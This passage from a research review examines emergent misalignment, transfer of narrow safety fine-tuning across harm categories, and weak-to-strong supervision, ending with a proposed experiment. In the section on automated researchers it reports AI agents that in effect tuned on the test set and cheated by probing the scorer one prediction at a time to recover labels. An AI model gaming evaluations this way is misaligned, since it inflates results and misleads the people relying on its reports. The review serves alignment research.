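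Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early preserved both alignment and performance on the narrow task. Some models may learn the narrow task first and become broadly misaligned only with further training.

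Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence for the resemblance explanation. Fine-tuning shifted activations on training and test prompts in moderately to highly similar ways. Activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning partly predicted which of them would produce misaligned answers afterwards. A shared trait could also explain both results if some questions bring it out more easily than others.

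The evidence for emergent alignment is more mixed. Harassment and chemical weapons are different subjects, but both sets of prompts are direct requests for something harmful that the model should refuse. The training and test prompts are therefore much more similar than code and politics are.

How much the training transferred also depended on the categories. Training on harassment worked well on harassment and on general harm, which includes graphic violence and discrimination, but left much higher rates of harm on chemical, biological and cybercrime prompts. Training on illegal activity did better in every category except harassment, but its lead ranged from about 1 percentage point on general harm to 30 on chemical and biological prompts. If fine-tuning moved only one general trait, one would expect this lead to be more even. Instead, it was largest on chemical, biological and cybercrime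 prompts, which often ask for help with something illegal. This partly fits the split between offensive content and practical wrongdoing suggested by Park and colleagues' residuals, although training on illegal activity also worked well on offensive content.

Both explanations probably hold to some degree, with a shared part that reaches every category and a further gain for categories close to the training data. Several experiments could measure how much each contributes:

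- Researchers could score each test prompt by its similarity to the nearest training prompt. A shared trait predicts that harm rates barely depend on this distance, and resemblance predicts that they rise with it.
- They could train a control model to refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as questions it lacks the information to answer. If it also refused more chemical and biological prompts, the gain would come from refusing in general.
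- They could add harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful ones. A model that had learned the style would refuse them, while a model with a better character should answer.
- They could ablate a candidate trait direction during narrow safety training. If the trained category still improved and the unseen ones didn't, the direction would account for the transfer.

Del Pinal and colleagues call for testing many more pairs of training and test categories, which would make the first comparison much more informative.

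### Why fine-tuning can transfer where a probe fails

Most of the probes in *False Sense of Security* caught fewer than a third of HarmBench's prompts after training on another dataset with many kinds of harm. Del Pinal and colleagues fine-tuned models on harassment alone, and those models gave safe answers to 75% of HarmBench's prompts. The two studies used different models and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but there are reasons to expect a gap between probes and fine-tuned models.

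Fine-tuning changes the model's own computation, whereas a probe can rely on phrasing that has no effect on the model's behaviour. If a small change to an existing character or refusal mechanism lowers the loss on harassment prompts, it also applies to any other prompt that activates that mechanism. A probe trained on the same prompts only fits a boundary and cannot adjust the mechanism.

Good transfer after fine-tuning is weak evidence of how a model represents harm, because training could make a shared refusal mechanism easier to trigger while leaving the harm signals as separate as before.

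The most useful comparison would train a probe and a fine-tuned model from the same starting point. Researchers could fit the probe to the helpful-only model's activations on the 500 harassment prompts and 500 ordinary prompts used for fine-tuning, then test both on the same unseen harms, with harmless prompts to measure false alarms. If only the fine-tuned model succeeded, the transfer would come from how the model uses its harm signals. If both succeeded, the signals for different harms would probably overlap.

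## Training strong models on weak labels for safety

In the fine-tuning studies, researchers chose which harms the training data covered, and the labels were mostly accurate. Labels from a weak supervisor leave out some harms and also contain mistakes. Weak-to-strong experiments study the mistakes, but few concern safety, and those few don't control which harms the labels cover.

### The 2023 experiments

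Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times as much computing power behind its training as the smallest. They chose three kinds of task:

- 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into yes-or-no questions
- chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best first move
- reward modelling, using OpenAI's own comparisons of ChatGPT answers

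The results differed a lot between tasks.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | More recovered | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Less recovered | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
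| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Still poor | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

The remedies did not generalize well across tasks. Passing labels through intermediate models, which Burns and colleagues call bootstrapping, helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. The confidence term slightly hurt small students.

Part of the shortfall came from students copying their supervisors' mistakes. On a yes-or-no task, a perfect student would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right. Plainly trained students often agreed noticeably more than that. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. In a separate test with artificial supervisors, students generalized better when the supervisors' errors were harder to imitate.

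In reward modelling, copying the supervisor hurt the student. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points, but a developer needs correct labels to identify the peak.

The most informative remedy was extra training in which Burns and colleagues had the model predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, without telling it which answers people preferred. This raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combined with ideal stopping, it brought the share to 30% to 40%, which is competitive with the other tasks. Because the extra training used no preference labels, it probably worked by making the relevant concept more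 salient inside the model. However, people or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the text may have revealed something about answer quality.

This is the study's best evidence that weak labels work when a concept is already salient. It also suggests that reward modelling went badly partly because pretraining had not made people's preferences salient enough.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may overstate how well training on weak labels will work for future models. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied the mistakes of a small model. Second, the pretraining data already contained people's answers to many of the tasks, which may have made the right answers easier to elicit. The second reason applies strongly to harm, since people often write about what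 is harmful and why.

### Preferences after 2023

Later researchers closed much more of the gap on preference data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

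One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, first searched the student's activations, without using labels, for a direction that gave consistent answers when the two replies swapped places. This search did not determine the direction's sign, so the method chose the sign that agreed with most of the weak labels. It then used agreement between the direction and the labels to decide which examples to train on.

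If a model already represents harm as a single direction, a supervisor may only need to indicate which end is harmful. Labels that are right only slightly more often than wrong can do this. If harm consisted of several unrelated directions, the labels would have to identify the harmful end of each one, and fraud labels would not identify the harmful end of the malware direction.

The score of 0.97 overstates how well the methods would work elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test set. Some also cheated, for example by changing one prediction at a time to work out the correct label from the score. The best method transferred to maths and coding data, while a second transferred only to maths. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained 0.5 points, which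 was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the base model's preferences well enough, which again points to salience.

Other work has kept the same score but changed the set-up. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports the average share of the performance gap recovered when GPT-2 supervises newer models. Plain training recovered 11% with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student and 30% with a 7-billion one, and 3% and 17% with two sizes of Llama. A method that combines three weak supervisors recovered 12% to 30% across the same four students. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the student identify where it needs weak labels instead of always using them.

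### New datasets, with weak and correct labels

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested weak-label training on three preference datasets for harmlessness and three for helpfulness. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Qwen. The researchers trained each supervisor and student on one dataset, then tested them on that dataset and the other two of the same type.

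They also trained strong models on correct labels, which let them split the student's shortfall on a new dataset into two parts:

shortfall = (ceiling − model trained on correct labels elsewhere) + (that model − student trained on weak labels elsewhere)

The ceiling here is a strong model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. With plain training, the average shortfall from this ceiling was 6.37 points, of which 5.22 came from training on a different dataset and a further 1.15 from the weak labels. About four-fifths of the shortfall would therefore have remained with correct labels.

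This is relevant to harm categories, but the datasets also differ in ways other than the harms they cover. Their prompts and answers vary in length and style, and different kinds of raters labeled them to different standards. The 5.22 points combine the effects of all these differences, so we can't tell from them how much a student loses because its labels omitted a kind of harm.

Le and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps the student's activations close to those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. It reduced the drop in performance caused by weak labels on new datasets from 1.15 points to 0.23. They also trained a linear probe on the finished students' activations, using correct preference labels from one dataset. The probe was 4.1 points more accurate for the student trained with the penalty than for the one trained without it. Burns and colleagues had found that fine-tuning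 on weak labels can make the right concept easier to read from a model's activations, and this result suggests that it can also damage some of what the model learned in pretraining.

### A pilot on safety, toxicity and legal reasoning

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) was an early attempt to apply the method to safety. The smallest GPT-2 model supervised the medium-sized one on the safety and legal tasks, while the toxicity experiments used GPT-1 and GPT-2.

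The safety task was to recognize unsafe prompts. Ye and colleagues combined 6,421 unsafe prompts from two benchmarks with 5,047 safe ones. The benchmarks contained too few safe prompts, so they had ChatGPT write more. They trained the supervisor on correct labels and used its predictions to train the student.

For toxicity, the models continued a piece of text, and an automated service scored the result. The supervisor learned from text with low toxicity scores, and the student learned from the supervisor's continuations.

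| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing unsafe prompts (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of continuations (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

The paper reports 0.373 for toxicity, but its formula gives (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259), or 0.63. The reported number is the share of the gap that remained.

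The third task was to judge whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The student did better than its supervisor there too, but worse than a model trained on correct labels.

Ye and colleagues also trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their votes. The better labels raised the student's safety score slightly, from 0.750 to 0.754. The supervisor's score rose more, from 0.725 to 0.731, so the share of the gap recovered fell from 0.18 to 0.17.

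The safety result is weak evidence about harm. ChatGPT wrote many of the safe prompts and the unsafe ones came from benchmarks, so a classifier could learn to separate them by source rather than by harm, as the harm probes in earlier sections did. The student was only a few times larger than its supervisor, and GPT-2 was too small to know much about harm that weak labels could elicit. In one of the paper's examples, both models failed to recognize an unsafe prompt and answered it. Ye and colleagues don't report results by category of harm.

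### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether four other desirable traits pass from a weak model to a strong one. A 2025 version of the work, under the names of Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, describes the experiments in detail. The main supervisor had 14 million parameters and the main student 410 million, both from the Pythia family. Each trait had its own task and measure:

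- For fairness, models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers measured the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to be high earners.
- For robustness to unfamiliar wording, models judged the sentiment of sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- For robustness to attack, models did six language tasks on text that someone had altered to mislead them.
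- For privacy, the researchers trained models on company emails and measured how much of the emails they could extract afterwards.

They also tried regularization, adding a term to the training loss that favours the trait. The fairness term, for example, penalizes predictions that vary with a person's sex. They counted a trait as transferring if the student did better on it than its supervisor but worse than the ceiling.

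| Regularized models | Fairness | Unfamiliar wording | Attack | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The gains were modest. When only the supervisor was regularized, accuracy on unfamiliar wording was 72% for the supervisor and 75% for the student. Across the experiments, regularization improved fairness and robustness to attack by up to 3 points and lowered task accuracy by no more than 1.5 points. Robustness to attack stopped transferring when the researchers regularized both models but used a larger, 70-million-parameter supervisor.

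Fairness transferred only when the student's own training included the fairness term. That term penalizes unfair predictions directly, using information about each person's sex that the weak labels don't contain. The improvement is therefore useful to a developer, but it provides little evidence about whether weak labels alone can elicit fairness.

Privacy differs from the other traits because it could not have met the definition of transfer, whatever the labels were like. Larger models memorize more of their training data, and even the ceiling model was no more private than the supervisor. Without regularization, the researchers could extract 18% of the email text from the supervisor and 45% from the student. Regularizing both models lowered these figures to 14% and 26%, so the student became much more private but never matched its supervisor.

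The table shows that success on one desirable trait doesn't guarantee success on another. It is only weak evidence that "safety" is several traits, some easier to elicit than others, because the differences come mostly from how the traits work and how the researchers measured them. Robustness here means accuracy on harder inputs, and privacy means not having memorized something. Neither is a concept that a model uses to decide whether a request is harmful, and the researchers didn't look for any of the traits in the activations.

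Tests of finished assistants give more direct evidence about harm categories. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of one safety test and below 70 in three others. Across the models in its safety tests, the average difference between a model's best and worst category was 16.8 points, smaller than the 47-point difference in the tests of resistance to jailbreaks. *aiXamine* attributes the pattern to training that raises refusals in targeted cases and doesn't generalize further. Some categories may also have harder test questions.

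### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

A developer with several weak supervisors might simply choose the most accurate, but accuracy is a poor guide when the student filters out some errors and copies others. For a student that learns the closest fit within its own features, Li and Cai give an exact formula:

student's error = floor + (the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent)

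The floor is the error that the student would have with perfect labels, and errors are average squared differences.

Suppose one supervisor mislabels a random 20% of prompts, and another reverses every label in one harm category that makes up 10% of prompts. If harmful prompts are labeled +1 and harmless ones −1, each mistake has a squared error of 4. The supervisors' mean squared errors are then 0.8 and 0.4, so the second looks twice as good.

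Now suppose the student has one feature for harm and another for that one category, and is trained on plenty of examples. The first supervisor's random mistakes follow neither feature, so they average out and shrink the student's output to 0.6 times the correct answer. This student has a squared error of 0.16 and classifies every prompt correctly. The second supervisor is more accurate, but its student can represent the mistake exactly and learns it, so that student has a squared error of 0.4 and gets every prompt in the category wrong.

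Li and Cai also simulated a collection of supervisors to test how often accuracy is misleading. The rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions, but only 0.34 when they had structure. Errors in harm labels are probably more like the structured ones, since a supervisor is likely to be bad at particular kinds of harm. All the paper's experiments are synthetic, so they don't show how often accuracy is misleading with real language models.

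*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) seems to give the opposite advice. It concludes from bounds on the student's error that the weak model must generalize well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It also advises against training the student for too long. The two positions are compatible. A very accurate supervisor makes few errors for any student to learn, so high accuracy is a good sign, but accuracy is a poor way to rank imperfect supervisors that make different kinds of mistakes.

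Choosing well therefore requires some correct labels, and Li and Cai point out that a random sample may miss rare cases. If a harm category makes up 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of it. A developer would do better to collect correct labels for each category separately.

### Are safety traits harder than capabilities?

The 0.18 for unsafe prompts is lower than the half of the gap that GPT-4 recovered on language tasks. This doesn't show that safety is harder to elicit, because the figures come from models that differ enormously in scale. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, but even there the performance gap recovered can mislead when the gap is small.

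The table shows three cases from Le and colleagues, with accuracy in percent.

| Student and dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 0.32 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 77.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | −0.89 |

In the last row, the ceiling was less than half a point above the supervisor, so a student that dropped by 0.4 points looks very bad. The gap was only about 0.08 points in a harmlessness dataset, where one method scored 1,537.5%.

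Raw gains in accuracy are steadier. On the dataset that supplied the labels, plainly trained students beat their supervisors by an average of 1.8 points for harmlessness and 0.6 for helpfulness. On new datasets, the averages were 1.7 and 3.2. Helpfulness gained more only on the new datasets, so there is no consistent sign that harmlessness is harder to elicit. Helpfulness is only a rough control, though, because it is not a pure capability either.

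Other differences also make a fair comparison difficult. The labels may be worse for one task than for another, since people disagree more about preferences than about the best move in a chess puzzle. A ceiling model that learns from inconsistent labels will score lower, which shrinks the gap. Toxicity scores, accuracy and extraction rates are also on different scales, so a one-point difference does not mean the same thing on each.

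Earlier safety training also matters. Le and colleagues used Llama models that had already been trained to act as assistants, so their students may have already learned most of what they could from the harmlessness labels. Burns and colleagues avoided this by starting from models that had only been pretrained.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines weak labels with controlled gaps in coverage, and a brief search turned up no others that do. Le and colleagues came closest, but they left out whole datasets rather than kinds of harm.

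*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares harm categories that were rare in its training data with common ones. The rare categories each made up less than 5% of the training prompts but together accounted for 39% of the test prompts. Its staged training method cut harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones, an encouraging reduction of about three-quarters in both. The paper doesn't test categories that were absent from training, or a weak supervisor.

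The missing experiment would start with matched prompts for 11 harm categories, like Park and colleagues'. Researchers would train one small supervisor on correct labels for six categories, then fine-tune four copies of a larger model that has had no safety training.

| Student | Source of the labels | Categories in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, partial | Supervisor | The supervisor's six |
| Correct, partial | Correct labels | The same six |
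| Weak, full | Supervisor, including categories it never studied | All 11 |
| Correct, full | Correct labels | All 11 |

The researchers would score every student on each category separately, using new prompts. For a category outside the six, the split that Le and colleagues used for datasets becomes

shortfall = (correct, full − correct, partial) + (correct, partial − weak, partial)

The first part is the performance lost by leaving the category out, and the second is the further loss from the supervisor's mistakes. If the second part is larger for omitted categories than for covered ones, weak labels and missing coverage make each other worse.

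Suppose a model trained on correct labels for every category scores 95% on an omitted category, a model trained on correct labels for only six categories scores 85%, and the student trained on weak labels for those six scores 78%. Leaving the category out lowered the score by 10 points, and the supervisor's mistakes lowered it by another 7. If the same mistakes lowered the score by only 3 points in the covered categories, the remaining 4 would come from the combination of the mistakes and the omission.

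The "weak, full" student would test a different risk. The supervisor would have to guess at labels for categories it wasn't trained on, and it might get some of them consistently wrong. Under the coverage model, a student that relies on one shared direction could correct these errors if the categories are similar enough, while a more flexible student might copy them. Comparing this student with the "weak, partial" one would show whether a developer should discard the supervisor's labels for categories it wasn't trained on.

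The control would be a concept that most likely has one shared direction. The best candidate is the truth of plain factual statements, since truth probes transfer well between kinds of fact. Researchers would divide the statements into 11 topics, such as cities, chemistry and Spanish words, and repeat all the training runs with labels that cover six of them. They would choose statements hard enough that the supervisor and ceiling score about the same as they do on harm. If those two scores were around 20 points apart, a one-point error would change the performance gap recovered by only 0.05.

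One hundred matched pairs would give 200 test prompts per category, and at 85% accuracy the standard error would be about 2.5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take roughly 1,300 prompts per category. Researchers would also need to rotate which six categories they keep, since some harms are more alike than others, and to remove prompts that fit both a covered and an omitted category.

Researchers should measure how similar the categories' harm directions are before any training, so that they can later test whether similarity predicts transfer. They should also test both how the student models classify prompts and how they respond to them, using the harmless counterpart of each harmful prompt to check for over-refusal.

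If a model lost much more accuracy on harm categories left out of training than on factual topics left out, with labels of the same quality, that would support the idea that a concept spread over many directions is harder to elicit. Similar losses would suggest that missing coverage hurts any concept about equally. If the model lost more accuracy on harm than on truth even with correct labels, and weak labels lowered accuracy only slightly further, a developer would gain more from labelling another category than from finding a better supervisor.
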